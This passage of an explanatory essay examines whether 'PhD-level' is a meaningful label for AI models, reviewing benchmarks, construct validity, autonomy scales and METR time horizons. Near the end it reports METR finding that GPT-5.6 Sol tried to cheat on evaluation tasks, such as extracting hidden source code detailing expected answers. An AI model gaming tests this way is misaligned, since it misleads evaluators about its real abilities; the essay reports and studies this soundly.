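The Olympiad scores also count against treating academic ranks as a ladder, because a school-level test can be harder than a graduate-level one. GPT-5.2 got 92% on "graduate-level" questions but 77% on problems in the style of the international olympiads, which are competitions for secondary-school pupils. The olympiad problems are harder for a model, and probably for many people with doctorates, because they require long chains of reasoning and the writers had filtered out the ones that models could do.

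OpenAI's announcement gives no expert baseline for either track, so the results can't show whether GPT-5.2 was better or worse than a doctoral student. The company also says that FrontierScience does not test whether a model can propose new hypotheses or work with real experiments. The test gives the model a question, and someone has already written down what a good answer contains.

### FrontierMath

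Epoch AI's FrontierMath has four tiers of difficulty, which correspond roughly to stages of a mathematician's training. The lowest has problems for a very good undergraduate, the next two require graduate study and beyond, and Tier 4 is at the level of research mathematics. Every problem has an answer that a computer can check. The higher tiers seem to be harder for AI as well, since Epoch AI's *Less than 70 percent of FrontierMath is within reach for today's models* found that models solved more of the problems in the lower tiers.

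When Epoch launched Tier 4 in July 2025, the best model solved about 5% of its 50 problems, according to the Chinese technology site QbitAI. In September 2026 GPT-6 Astra scored 97.6%, which OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* rounds to 98%. Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 reached 87.8%, according to Vellum. QbitAI reports that Astra later solved the last problem no AI had solved, and that Epoch then declared the tier saturated, 14 months after its launch.

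The two scores come from different versions of the test. In its earlier analysis, Epoch knew of uncorrected errors in 2% of all FrontierMath problems and allowed for 10% to be safe. Its June 2026 revision addressed errors in 42% of all the problems and left 43 problems in Tier 4. A model can't get credit for a correct answer when the answer key is wrong, so the corrections may explain some of the increase, but not all of it, because most FrontierMath problems had no known error.

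Vellum also reports Epoch's disclosure that OpenAI paid to develop FrontierMath and has exclusive access to part of it. This doesn't mean that OpenAI trained on the problems, but a test is more convincing when the top-ranked company hasn't seen any of it.

Of these tests, Tier 4 provides the strongest support for giving AI a high rank, since a mathematician with a doctorate in a different area would struggle with most of it. It still differs from research because the solver knows that an answer exists and that another person has found it, whereas a doctoral student can spend a year trying to prove a statement that turns out to be false.

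### Humanity's Last Exam and CritPt

Nearly 1,000 experts contributed to Humanity's Last Exam, a set of 2,500 questions in mathematics (41% of the test), the sciences and the humanities. The University of Sydney's *AI is failing 'Humanity's Last Exam'* (2026) gives examples such as translating ancient Palmyrene script and stating how many paired tendons a particular bone supports in a hummingbird. The organisers rejected any question that a leading model could answer, so the first scores, in early 2025, were bound to be low. GPT-4o scored 2.7% and o1 scored 8%.

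By January 2026, Gemini 3 Pro Preview had reached 38.3%. In September, Vellum's summary of OpenAI's table listed Claude Fable 5.1 at 65.0% and GPT-6 Astra at 57.2%. Both used tools, which may account for part of the increase. Astra trailed on this test in the same month that it led on GPQA, so a company claiming to have the most expert model could cite whichever test favored it.

Despite its title, "Humanity's Last Exam" says that a high score would show expert-level performance on closed questions but "would not alone suggest autonomous research capabilities". Artificial Analysis has since replaced the exam in its main index with HLE-Diamond, which has 500 reasoning questions and 500 knowledge questions. This split at least lets testers report reasoning and knowledge separately, the two abilities that people argue about on GPQA.

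CritPt covers only physics. It has 71 "research-level" problems, each with several parts. A model answers with a number, a formula or a short computer program, so guessing is of little use. The revised version, CritPt v2, has 70 problems and lets models write and run code. Artificial Analysis includes the 40 hardest in its index. Artificial Analysis' *OpenAI has the #2 model in the Intelligence Index* (2026) reports that in November GPT-6.2 Astra, a newer version of Astra, came second to Claude Fable 5.2 on both the hard CritPt problems and HLE-Diamond.

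### What "graduate-level" describes

In most of these tests, the academic label describes people's training much more than their daily work. GPQA, for example, is called graduate-level because people with graduate training wrote its questions and can answer them.

| Test | What the label refers to | What the model must produce |
|---|---|---|
| GPQA | The training of those who write and can answer the questions | One of four options |
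| FrontierScience-Olympiad | A competition for school pupils | A number, formula or short phrase |
| FrontierScience-Research | The scientists who wrote the problems, and a part of their work | An essay marked out of ten |
| FrontierMath | The training that a problem requires | An answer that a computer can check |
| Humanity's Last Exam | The expertise that a question requires | A short answer |
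| CritPt | The difficulty of problems in physics research | A number, formula or short program |

FrontierScience-Research comes closest to describing doctoral work, and solving one of its problems would take a PhD student an afternoon. If the tests covered the botany student's project, she might have to name the hormone that makes leaves fall for GPQA, and explain how light and warmth could each delay the process for FrontierScience. Neither test would require her to notice, after ten weeks of photographs, that the street was warmer than the park.

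Epoch AI's *RIP Classic Reasoning Benchmarks. What's Next?* (2026) describes the usual recipe for a reasoning test: only text, answers that are easy to grade, and tasks that human experts can do in several hours. The recipe is practical because such tests are cheap to run on every new model. Epoch now considers it obsolete and wants tests to drop at least one of its elements, for example by using the peer review and prize juries that already judge people's work. It admits that such tests take more time and money.

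The Scientific Discovery Evaluation (SDE) is a set of questions designed to be closer to actual research. More than 30 researchers, from universities including Cornell and MIT and from the AI company Deep Principle, wrote 1,125 questions based on 43 situations from their own projects, such as working out a molecule's structure from a laboratory measurement. The Decoder's *New benchmark shows LLMs still can't do real scientific research* reports the first results, from late 2025. GPT-5 averaged 66%, compared with 86% on GPQA Diamond. It scored 85% on planning how to synthesise a molecule, but only 23% on identifying a structure from nuclear magnetic resonance, a standard technique in chemistry. A project that needs both skills will probably fail at identifying the structure.

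SDE also has eight small projects, in which a model proposes a hypothesis, tests it, usually by computer, and revises it based on the result. No model led on every project, and scores on the questions were a poor guide to performance on the projects. Models that had done well on questions about planning a synthesis proposed routes that did not work. But GPT-5 and two other models found the best metal compounds among millions of candidates, even though they had done badly on questions about the same kind of compound.

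The Decoder's headline is too broad for this evidence, which covers eight projects and models that are about a year old. Newer models may do much better on all eight projects. The mismatch is still a serious problem for anyone who infers research ability from a test score, because a high score did not guarantee a working result and a low score did not rule one out.

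## What does an academic rank leave out when it describes an AI?

Academic ranks rely on the fact that abilities tend to go together in people. A chemist who can answer hard questions about planning a synthesis can usually plan one, so a supervisor who had only tested people would not expect the mismatch between questions and projects on the Scientific Discovery Evaluation. For people, an exam that covers a few abilities is also evidence about others it didn't test. An employer who sees "PhD" on an application assumes that the applicant can also keep notes and admit that an experiment has failed. An AI system may pass the same exam without having those abilities, so its result supports a weaker conclusion.

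### What an exam result predicts

Suppose that 100 doctoral students sit an exam in their first year. (All the numbers in this example are invented.) Sixty pass, and 50 of them go on to finish a research project. Of the 40 who fail, 10 finish a project anyway. The completion rates are:

passed: 50 / 60 = 83%

failed: 10 / 40 = 25%

Of the 100 students, 60 finish their projects, so a professor who picks a student at random has a 60% chance of picking one who will finish. If she picks a student who passed the exam, the chance is 83%. The exam includes no project, but passing it still predicts finishing one, because the knowledge and work habits that help students pass also help them finish.

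Suppose that 100 AI systems take the same exam. Sixty pass again, but only 20 can finish a project, and the systems that passed are no more likely to be among those 20 than the systems that failed.

| Invented figures | Passed and finished | Failed and finished |
|---|---|---|
| Doctoral students | 50 of 60 (83%) | 10 of 40 (25%) |
| AI systems | 12 of 60 (20%) | 8 of 40 (20%) |

A buyer who knows only the students' record will expect a system that passed the exam to have an 83% chance of finishing a project. The real chance is 20%, the same as for a system that failed. The exam result is correct, but the buyer has applied the students' rate to AI systems.

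In The Yale Review's *Jagged Intelligence*, the computer scientist Melanie Mitchell writes that one kind of skill in a person often predicts similar skills, but "this is not the case in the jagged landscape of AI". Part of her explanation is that exams for people rest on unstated assumptions, such as that the candidate has not memorised thousands of books. A reader commenting on *What is "PhD-Level Intelligence"?* (2025), a post on the theoretical computer science blog Computational Complexity, similarly suggests that oral exams work well for humans because humans can't remember lots of material without understanding it.

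Mitchell's claim is too strong if it means that one of a model's abilities predicts nothing about another. Desai, Truong and colleagues (2026), in *What AI Benchmarks Actually Measure*, ranked 53 models on 56 benchmarks, 17 of which test capabilities such as reasoning and knowledge. The rankings often agreed as closely between tests of different capabilities as between tests of the same one, and models that do well on one kind of test tend to do well on the others.

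Some of that agreement probably comes from the wide range of model sizes, just as vocabulary would rise with shoe size in a group that ran from toddlers to adults. The largest open model had over a thousand times as many parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model) as the smallest. Desai and colleagues also left out any task that took more than one exchange or needed a person to grade it, so none of their tests resembles a research project.

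But suppose that AI systems that pass the exam are also more likely to be able to finish a project. Of the 20 systems that can finish one, 18 are among the 60 that passed and two are among the 40 that failed. That is 30% of those that passed and 5% of those that failed, a sixfold difference, compared with about threefold for students. The exam is then very useful for choosing between systems. But a buyer who expects 83% of the systems that passed to finish a project will still be badly disappointed, because that figure came from students. An academic rank can lead to the same mistake even when a model's abilities are closely related to each other.

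### Construct validity

Construct validity is the degree to which a test measures what its makers say it measures. Psychologists developed the idea for qualities such as personality, which nobody can observe directly. A written test on road signs, for example, has high construct validity for knowledge of road signs and very little for steering.

*Measuring what Matters* (Bean, Kearns and colleagues, 2025), a study led by the Oxford Internet Institute, examined how well the makers of AI benchmarks deal with this problem. It started with 46,114 papers from six leading conferences on machine learning and language processing, published between 2018 and 2024. A keyword search cut these to 2,189, and a small language model cut them to 522. Then 29 experts reviewed the rest by hand and kept 445, each with a new or substantially changed benchmark. They answered the same questions about each paper: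 what ability the benchmark was meant to measure, what tasks it used, how it scored them, and what its makers concluded.

About 22% of the benchmark papers (97) did not define what they were measuring. Of the definitions in the rest, 48% were contested, so only about two in five benchmarks had a definition that most specialists would accept. Statistical tests or estimates of uncertainty were used to compare models in 16% of the papers, and 53% offered evidence that the benchmark was valid. Fewer than 10% of the benchmarks used complete real-world tasks. A score can't support an academic rank without a comparison to a human baseline, which only 32% of the papers included.

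The percentages are less certain than they look. Only 46 papers had two reviewers, whose agreement was moderate (0.52 on a scale where 1 is perfect and 0 is chance). The review also leaves out tests that companies publish without formal peer review, and it ended before FrontierScience and FrontierMath's Tier 4 existed. It describes the field's general practices and can't show whether a particular newer test is valid.

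Bean and colleagues make eight recommendations. Benchmark makers should define the ability they want to measure, separate it from other skills the test happens to require, choose questions that represent the whole task, and explain the limits of any material they reuse. They should also check whether models have already seen the questions, report statistical uncertainty, study the errors, and justify the step from the score to the ability. One of the paper's examples shows the risk of reusing exams written for people. AIME, a school mathematics competition, does not allow calculators, so its writers choose numbers that make the arithmetic easy. A model's score would therefore be a poor guide to how it handles larger numbers.

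They also apply their checklist to GSM8K, a well-known set of primary-school arithmetic problems. They judge it a generally valid test of school mathematics, though models do much worse on new problems of the same kind, probably because the original ones had leaked. They ask for more clarity when people stretch a result from "math problems" to "logical reasoning". Calling a model "PhD-level" because of its score on 198 multiple-choice questions stretches a result much further.

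Even a good test can have a misleading name. BBQ is a social bias test, and often the only one companies report for a new model. But Desai and colleagues found that its accuracy scores rank models more as reasoning tests do than as other bias tests do, so it may largely measure reasoning.

"PhD-level" fails the first recommendation because the people who use the phrase seldom define it. A Computational Complexity post proposes defining it as the ability to understand a well-presented research paper or talk in the field. Many doctoral programmes test this with an oral exam on a list of papers. The post's author tried it on GPT-5 with two recent papers on Dijkstra's algorithm, which finds the shortest route through a network. One paper showed that the algorithm was optimal and the other that it was not. He thought GPT-5 would probably have passed, but he had never got a language model to make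 real progress on an open question, and he concluded that models could not replace the PhD students who do the research. His definition covers only a small part of a doctorate, but it is specific enough to test a model against.

### Wilke's account of what a PhD requires

*Closing my tabs (Sep 5 2025)* (Turner, 2025) summarises the computational biologist Claus Wilke's view that success in a doctorate depends on traits such as discipline, resilience, curiosity, empathy and a strong sense of ethics, all of which matter more than raw intelligence. If Wilke is right, "PhD-level intelligence" is a strange thing to advertise, because intelligence is not the main difference between people who finish a doctorate and those who don't.

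Wilke, quoted on the data-visualisation site FlowingData, says AI models presumably have the tenacity for a PhD as long as somebody pays for the computing. But he thinks they can't reason, reflect on their own work, or build an accurate mental model of their topic and update it over time. Most importantly, he says, doctoral research takes place at the edge of human knowledge, so the researcher must deal with facts that few people have encountered or written about.

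Wilke's list of traits combines what a project needs with what a human needs to get through one. The botany student needed resilience because a wasted autumn is discouraging. A program that doesn't get discouraged can do without resilience, but it still has to notice that the autumn was wasted. That makes the mental model the most important item on the list, because the student had to start thinking of her street as a place with more heat as well as more light.

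The argument about the edge of knowledge has weakened since Wilke wrote in 2025. In February 2026 a group of physicists published a new formula for how gluons, the particles that hold quarks together, interact in a special case. GPT-5.2 had proposed the formula, and an internal OpenAI version of the model had worked on the proof for about 12 hours. Krys spent four years of a doctorate on such calculations. In *On theoretical physics, AI and human creativity*, he puts his chance of finding the proof without strong help at under 5% and doubts that most of his fellow students would have done better. The physicists didn't release the transcript, so he can't say how much they helped the model. But very few people had written about the problem, and a language model contributed a great deal to solving it.

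### Uneven ability and unusual breadth

On the day OpenAI launched GPT-5 and compared it to a PhD-level expert, the sociologist Kieran Healy asked it how many times the letter *b* appears in "blueberry", and it got the answer wrong. In an update to *blueberry hill*, Healy (2025) adds that one of his students asked it too and got the right answer. The inconsistency is arguably worse than the mistake, because a person who can count letters once can nearly always do it again.

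The Yale Review essay gives a more systematic example. Oliver picks 44 kiwis on Friday, 58 on Saturday and twice Friday's number on Sunday, "but 5 of them were a bit smaller than average". The smaller kiwis still count, so he has 190. Researchers at Apple added irrelevant details like this one to simple word problems, and every model they tested did substantially worse.

These examples go out of date quickly, and a model from late 2026 may not be fooled by the kiwi problem. But new ones kept appearing. In the spring of 2026 Krys, who was deeply impressed by the gluon proof, wondered how AI could do new theoretical physics and not know that someone has to drive a car to the carwash to wash it there. A list of silly mistakes is now a weaker objection than it was, but predicting the next mistake remains a serious problem. Users therefore have to test a model on the actual work, including the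 parts that seem too easy to test.

A rank can also make a system sound less capable than it is. Humanity's Last Exam includes questions on hummingbird tendons and, according to the University of Sydney, on identifying closed syllables in Biblical Hebrew. No single specialist knows both subjects. Krys explains how narrow a real doctorate is. He shared a room for years with other particle physics students and often couldn't follow their work. He understood about 90% of the gluon paper, but about 30% of the one in which the same physicists extended the result to gravity.

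Breadth is useful in research because a method that is routine in one field may be unknown in the next. *Thoughts on AI in academia*, a post on The Infinitesimal, describes 18 attempts by models, two of which stood out because the model used an off-the-shelf approach that the researcher writing the post had not thought of, and it worked very well. The post says "There are a lot of 'shelves' in science", and that knowing which one to use is often much of the work. The same models also made many mistakes far below PhD level, such as repeatedly inventing an option for a computer command.

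Some scholars would not compare AI to a person at all. According to The Yale Review, they see language models as a technology that gives people access to what others have learned, as libraries and the printing press do. A university library contains far more knowledge than any professor who uses it, but academic ranks don't apply to it.

### Learning, choosing questions and answering for mistakes

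Doctoral students change as researchers by their fourth year. In September 2025 another reader of Computational Complexity wrote that the best models were as insightful as any good PhD student in a 30-minute conversation, but could not spend months on one problem and learn from it. The objection about time has weakened. OpenAI's model spent 12 hours on the gluon proof, which is much longer than 30 minutes though still far short of months, and researchers now measure how long a task a model can complete.

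The second half has held up better. When the physicists moved on to gravity, they gave GPT-5.2 Pro the full gluon paper and told it to study the key steps. That worked well, and the new paper came out 15 days after the date on the transcript. So good notes can replace some of what a student would remember. But a student also learns which approaches tend to fail, and much of this never gets into a paper. Krys wonders whether models could, like apprentices, acquire such intuition from thousands of conversations with professional physicists, and is unsure whether present methods can produce it.

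Krys also ran a small experiment on choosing questions. The gluon paper began when its human authors doubted a textbook argument that a certain quantity must always be zero. Krys asked Claude Opus 4.6 about the argument, with web search switched off, and tried each version of his question three or four times. When he asked whether the argument had exceptions, the model never considered the one the physicists had found. It spotted the flaw only after he told it the argument failed under special conditions and asked which ones.

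The experiment involved one argument and one family of models. Krys admits he would have done no better with the open question, since he had used the result throughout his doctorate and had no reason to doubt it. The finding is therefore weak evidence against calling a model a doctoral student, whose supervisor often supplies the question, but strong evidence against calling it a professor, because choosing questions is a large part of a professor's job.

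Philosophers disagree about how much the ability to form goals matters for intelligence in general. Leiter Reports' *Do LLMs already have human-level intelligence?* (2026) notes that Eddy Chen, David Danks and two colleagues think language models already have human-level intelligence. A contributor to Daily Nous' *Is Artificial General Intelligence Here?* thinks a generally intelligent system must be able to form new goals when its situation changes. The defenders of AI whom this contributor criticises concede that current models do not form independent goals. Both sides could agree about what a model does in a laboratory and still disagree about whether to call it intelligent. For someone choosing a research assistant, this limitation matters more than the label, because a person will still have to set the goals.

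Better models have done least to weaken the objection about responsibility for mistakes. A researcher who publishes a false result can lose her reputation or her job, so she has a strong reason to check it, while a model has no reputation or job to lose. In the gravity project, the physicists told GPT-5.2 Pro that it could mark any step it was unsure about in red. This was sensible, but the people who signed the paper were still responsible for the steps it left unmarked. If models make fewer mistakes, those people will have less to correct, but the remaining mistakes may be harder to find. Krys expects fewer and fewer people to be able to judge such work.

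### In defence of ranks

Ranks are also rough descriptions of people. Two botanists with doctorates from the same department may differ a lot in how well they write, count or choose questions. Employers still find the degree useful as a first guess, which they check by reading the thesis, calling the supervisor and holding an interview. A rank does little harm to an AI buyer who also treats it as a first guess and checks it.

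A rank also helps a general audience see the direction of AI progress. Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (2024) put GPT-4 at "college/master's-level" and promised that PhD-level AI, capable of new ideas and strategic decisions, would come soon. This defines a doctorate poorly, but it correctly forecast that models would do harder intellectual work. *Artificial Intelligence as Strange Intelligence* questions even this use of ranks, because a rising curve makes sense only if intelligence can be ordered along a single line. The similar rankings that Desai and colleagues found give some support for placing models roughly along such a line. Placing people on the same line is much harder, since a system that can prove what Krys could not may be worse than a child at planning a trip to the carwash.

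Ranks are easiest to defend when the speaker names the task. Krys says that GPT-5.2's work on the gluon formulas implies "a PhD-level skillset" because the model simplified very long expressions, which takes good judgement about what to rewrite and in what order. He adds that a PhD student spends a large part of the week on such "grindwork", and that it's unreasonable to ignore AI's contribution until someone can tell a model to go and do theoretical physics. A group that needs forty pages of algebra simplified may not care whether the system could also run a laboratory.

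A FlowingData post about Wilke's argument suggests that most people want immediate answers and "a diligent intern" rather than a PhD-level assistant. The post's joke is that a real PhD assistant would reply with more questions, take five to seven years to reach an uncertain answer, and then move on to a different interest.

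## What other scales are there for AI research ability?

An academic rank doesn't specify how much help the system had, how long the work would take a person, or which people the system outperformed. Several groups of researchers have built scales that each measure one of these. Most grade autonomy, meaning how little humans intervene. Others compare a system with a percentile of skilled people, or measure the length of the tasks it can finish.

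### Levels of autonomy

King (2026), in *The Past and Future of AI Scientists*, proposes six levels of autonomy for AI systems that do science.

| Level | What the system does | What humans do |
|---|---|---|
| 0: No scientific autonomy | Only the calculations, searches or conversions that someone requests | Formulate the question, hypotheses, experiments and conclusions |
| 1: Task autonomy | One bounded task, such as analysing a dataset | Define the task, supply the inputs and interpret the result |
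| 2: Workflow autonomy | Several linked tasks, perhaps including proposals for experiments | Control the research and intervene repeatedly |
| 3: Closed-loop autonomy | Chooses, runs and analyses experiments on a fixed question | Set the objective, the available actions and the limits |
| 4: Research-programme autonomy | Forms its own sub-questions and hypotheses in a broad field, tests them and reports conclusions | Set high-level goals, resources, ethical limits and review points |
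| 5: Open-ended scientific autonomy | Identifies important problems and invents concepts and methods | Nothing within the discovery process |

In the botany student's project, a program that scored her 600 photographs would be at level 1. A level 4 system could start from a broad instruction to study street lighting and trees, and come up with the question about leaf fall on its own.

King writes that the levels "do not by themselves measure intelligence or scientific merit". He thinks a level 3 system can make important discoveries and a level 5 system may produce results that are wrong or hardly matter. He wants developers to report ability, reliability and the importance of the results separately from autonomy.

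King's early work shows why. Adam, a robot that he and his colleagues described in 2009, chose experiments on yeast genes, carried them out, interpreted the results and revised its hypotheses. That is at least level 3 by the definitions above. A mathematician who asks GPT-6 Astra for one proof and checks it herself is using Astra at level 1, although Astra has far more scientific knowledge than Adam had.

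The person who sets up a system therefore partly decides its level. Feng, McDonald and Zhang (2025) base their scale on this idea in *Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents*. The scale's five levels are named after the user's role: operator, collaborator, consultant, approver and observer. The paper treats autonomy as a design decision, so a very capable agent has low autonomy if it must consult its user before every action, and a weak one can have high autonomy on simple tasks.

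This makes autonomy levels easy to inflate, because a developer can raise a system's level just by no longer checking its work. King's answer is to report reliability alongside the level. Even without a reliability figure, a journal editor can learn from the level which decisions a person made and can answer for, which the label "PhD-level" doesn't show.

### Four autonomy scales compared

*AutoResearch AI* (2026), a survey of research automation, has five levels, L0 to L4. *Toward Trustworthy Autonomous Science* (Ferreira da Silva, Abolhasani and colleagues, 2026) adopts a three-level scale from earlier surveys: tool, analyst and scientist. *The Agentic Researcher* (Zimmer, Pelleriti and colleagues, 2026), a practical guide for mathematicians and machine-learning researchers, uses levels 0 to 4 and calls the highest "research associate". The table shows roughly how the four scales correspond.

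| Division of work | King | *AutoResearch AI* | Ferreira da Silva and colleagues | Zimmer and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| People use only ordinary software | 0 | L0 | | 0: Classical |
| AI helps with single steps | 1 | L1 | Tool | 1: Consultant; 2: Typist |
| AI carries out several steps and people check the results | 2–3 | L2 | Analyst | 3: Collaborator; 4: Research associate |
| AI leads the project within human goals | 4 | L3 | Scientist | |
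| AI also chooses the problems | 5 | L4 | Scientist | |

The match is rough partly because *AutoResearch AI* builds reliability into its levels. A system reaches L3 only if its results are credible without a person routinely checking each stage. The AI Scientist, which goes from an idea to a written machine-learning paper, is still at L2 because researchers have to judge whether the paper is valid and new. King's levels measure how much people intervene, whereas L3 and L4 also require the results to be reliable without that intervention. This is more useful to a buyer, but it combines autonomy with reliability, which King deliberately keeps separate.

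Google's AI co-scientist, in which several agents propose, debate and rank biomedical hypotheses, has received two different grades. Wei, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *From AI for Science to Agentic Science*, place it at the third of their four levels, "full agentic discovery", where an AI carries out the whole discovery cycle with minimal human intervention. *AutoResearch AI* places it at L2. The lower grade seems right. Laboratories have confirmed some of the system's hypotheses, but Ferreira da Silva and colleagues point out that people chose the problems and ran the physical experiments. By Wei and colleagues' definitions, it arguably belongs one level lower, with systems that complete part of the research and then return control to a scientist.

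"Research associate" has a similar problem, because many universities give that title to postdocs. In Zimmer and colleagues' framework, the researcher brings the idea and outlines the goals, the measures of success and approaches that already failed. The agent then runs experiments for hours or days, while the researcher checks its reports, redirects it and verifies the results. A doctoral supervisor does much the same for a student. The framework gets the highest grade on its own scale but would get only L2 on the scale in *AutoResearch AI*, so "level 4" means little unless the speaker names the scale.

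The top of every scale is still empty or disputed. *AutoResearch AI* finds no mature example of L3 and treats L4 as an ideal. In July 2026, Ferreira da Silva and colleagues knew of no verified case of an agent making a new discovery and confirming it by experiment entirely on its own.

### Different levels within one project

A single grade can also hide large differences between the parts of a project. *ZGCM-1* (2026) describes how a team at Zhongguancun Academy in Beijing built a language model with extensive help from AI agents. Nine core contributors rated the agents' autonomy on 11 kinds of task, from L1 (basic assistance) to L5 (full autonomy, including the choice of research objectives). The team then agreed on a level for each task.

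Running and monitoring experiments reached L4, as did deployment (putting the finished model into use). At L4, agents plan and carry out work independently within human objectives. Designing the model's architecture and its learning algorithm reached only L2, at which agents follow procedures that people specify. The other seven tasks were at L3. Only one of the 99 individual ratings was L5.

The team's 11 levels average exactly 3, but L3 is wrong for four of the tasks, including the two that determine what sort of model the team builds. The average also has no clear meaning, because the step from L2 to L3 may differ in size from the step from L3 to L4. The lowest level is a better guide to whether the project could run without people, since one L2 task is enough to require them. Estimating how much labour the agents save requires knowing how many hours each task used to take.

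These are nine people's judgments of how they work, and the team says they are not standardised measurements. The pattern is still plausible, because an agent can see immediately whether a cluster job has crashed, while a bad design may take weeks to detect. Zimmer and colleagues likewise expect researchers to use different levels for different tasks within one project. Anthropic grades the automation of its own research task by task.

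### Separate grades for autonomy and significance

In mathematics, an AI may work alone and still produce something of little interest. *Lectures on AI for Mathematics* (2026) reports that Aletheia, a research agent from Google DeepMind, produced the mathematical content of a whole paper without human intervention, after the research team had asked it to calculate certain constants called eigenweights. Aletheia also went through 700 open problems and solved four autonomously. Experts confirmed that these solutions were correct and previously unrecorded. All of these results would get the same autonomy level, and so would a proof of a famous conjecture that an AI found without human help.

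The Google DeepMind team behind Aletheia has proposed giving each result two grades. The first is for autonomy, meaning whether the mathematics was done mainly by people, by people and AI together, or essentially by the AI alone. The second is for significance, from negligible novelty to a landmark breakthrough. With separate grades, a company could not use a high grade for autonomy to suggest that a result is important.

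Even the autonomy grade needs a definition of working alone. *Artificial Intelligence and the Structure of Mathematics* (2026) reports that experts do not yet agree that an AI has made any mathematical discovery alone, apart from computer searches in very restricted areas. The disagreement may be mostly about who chose the question. Aletheia worked alone after people had told it what to calculate, but a stricter definition would require it to find something worth calculating. The paper also considers an AI that pursues whatever it finds interesting. Its work would rank highest for autonomy but might have no significance, because it could develop a separate "AI mathematics" that people already know or don't care about.

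A provisional grade for significance that people can revise seems better than none, even though experts may disagree and some results look unimportant for decades. Journals already ask reviewers to judge the importance of human work within months.

### Google DeepMind's Levels of AGI

Meredith Ringel Morris and colleagues at Google DeepMind published *Levels of AGI* in 2023. AGI stands for artificial general intelligence, roughly an AI that can match people across most intellectual work. The framework ranks a system by the share of skilled adults it outperforms. An "emerging" system is about as good as an unskilled person or somewhat better. A "competent" system is at least at the 50th percentile of skilled adults, an "expert" at the 90th and a "virtuoso" at the 99th. A "superhuman" system is better than everyone.

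Each level has a narrow and a general version. AlphaFold, which predicts the shapes of proteins, was superhuman in its narrow field, while the ChatGPT of 2023 reached only "emerging" as a general system. This partly answers Hassabis's complaint about "PhD intelligences", because a system can be called an expert in some subjects without being called one in all of them. The framework also has levels of autonomy, which *Defining AI Agents* (Lassiter and Bent, 2026) includes in its review of ways to evaluate agents.

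Weil was making a percentile claim when he said that OpenAI's models were better than 90% of graduate students. Testing it properly would require giving the same work to a large sample of students and ranking the results. For example, a hundred botanists could each design a study of street lamps and leaf fall, and judges could rank an AI's design among theirs without knowing which was the AI's. But no hundred professors have all run the same five-year research programme, so there are no percentiles for the upper ranks of research. The framework is therefore hard to apply to research, but it does require a comparison with actual people, which most of the benchmarks that Bean and colleagues reviewed lacked.

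### METR's time horizon

METR, a non-profit in Berkeley that tests AI models, measures the length of the tasks they can complete. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (2025) introduced the 50% time horizon, which is how long humans take to do tasks that a model completes with a 50% success rate.

METR first times people with the relevant expertise on a large set of software and research tasks. Each model then attempts each task about eight times, according to Epoch AI's *METR Time Horizons*. Finally, METR fits a logistic curve, an S-shaped curve that falls from near 100% to near 0%, to the model's success rate against the logarithm of the human time. In simplified form, the curve is:

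*p* = 1 / (1 + (*t* / *h*)^*b*)

Here *p* is the model's chance of success, *t* is the time a person needs and *h* is the model's time horizon. *b* sets how quickly *p* falls as tasks get longer. When *t* equals *h*, *t* / *h* is 1, so *p* is 1/2 whatever *b* is.

Suppose a model has a 50% horizon of 60 minutes and *b* is 1. It has an 80% chance of completing a task that takes a person 15 minutes, and a 20% chance of completing one that takes four hours. So its 80% horizon is 15 minutes, a quarter of its 50% horizon. METR publishes both horizons for real models, and the shorter one is more useful to someone who needs dependable work.

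*Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance* (Lee, 2026) gives METR's estimates up to February 2026, most of which appear below, rounded. The last figure comes from *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, which METR updates as it tests new models.

| Model | Date | 50% time horizon |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | 2022 | 30 seconds |
| GPT-4 | March 2023 | 4 minutes |
| o1 | December 2024 | 40 minutes |
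| GPT-5 | August 2025 | 3 hours |
| GPT-5.2 | December 2025 | About 6 hours |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | February 2026 | 12 hours |
| Claude Mythos Preview | Spring 2026 | At least 16 hours |

From GPT-4 to Opus 4.6, the horizon grew 180-fold in 35 months, doubling every four to five months. But METR's confidence interval for Opus 4.6 runs from 5 to 66 hours, so the doubling time could be anything from three and a half to five and a half months. David Rein, who led the work on GPQA and now works at METR, called the measurement "extremely noisy".

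METR considers readings above 16 hours unreliable because it lacks tasks long enough to measure them. The original task set ranged from one second to 16 hours of human work, according to METR's *How Does Time Horizon Vary Across Domains?* (2025). To find the point where a model succeeds half the time, METR needs tasks that the model usually fails as well as tasks that it usually completes.

If *b* is 1 in the formula, a model with a 32-hour horizon should complete 67% of 16-hour tasks, and one with a 64-hour horizon should complete 80%. On ten such tasks, that is about seven successes versus eight, so one lucky run could make the horizon appear to double.

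Cheating adds further uncertainty. In June, METR (2026) reported that GPT-5.6 Sol's result depended heavily on how METR counted the model's attempts to cheat, such as extracting hidden source code that detailed the expected answer. Counting these attempts as successes rather than failures gives a longer horizon. Sol's detected cheating rate was higher than that of any public model METR had tested in the same harness.

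### Do time horizons apply to real research?

METR's tasks are also tidier than most work. In *Against the METR graph*, Witkin lists several differences that METR acknowledges: a computer can score every task, no task requires working with other agents, and few involve scarce resources or severe consequences for mistakes. He also objects that the human completion times come from a very small and biased sample of METR's peers. If those people were unusually slow or fast, every model's horizon would be wrong, though the trend from one model to the next would be less affected.

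Naam goes further in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, arguing that data from inside OpenAI and Google show much shorter horizons on real work. He also argues that OpenAI's 80% horizon grew far more slowly between June and October 2026 than extrapolations of METR's chart predicted. His criticism is strongest against those extrapolations, because METR's measurement of success on a particular set of tasks can be correct even if the same model does much worse on a messy project.

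METR has since moved towards that kind of work. In September, METR (2026) tested Claude Opus 5.5 on five tasks, including a set of conceptual arguments and a contest to train a small language model quickly. On 20 November it published a larger update by Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026), *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*. In the full title, these capabilities are also described as "getting harder to measure".

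METR's update includes much longer and more open-ended tasks, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), which summarises a report in MIT Technology Review. Some capabilities continued to improve exponentially, but models were weaker where the work required judgment. They were worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments, and METR's staff considered none of the new AI tests the models designed useful. Even so, METR rated newer models such as Opus 5.5 "borderline above the bar" at designing tests, up from "clearly below the bar" a year earlier.

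Both results matter for research because a project needs someone to decide what to test as well as someone to run the test. Of these scales, time horizons are still the most informative about change over time, because hours are a real unit and METR can add harder tasks when the old ones run out. But METR's Matt Putz expects trends to remain difficult to establish for work that is hard to verify, which includes much of what professors do.

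### One system on three scales

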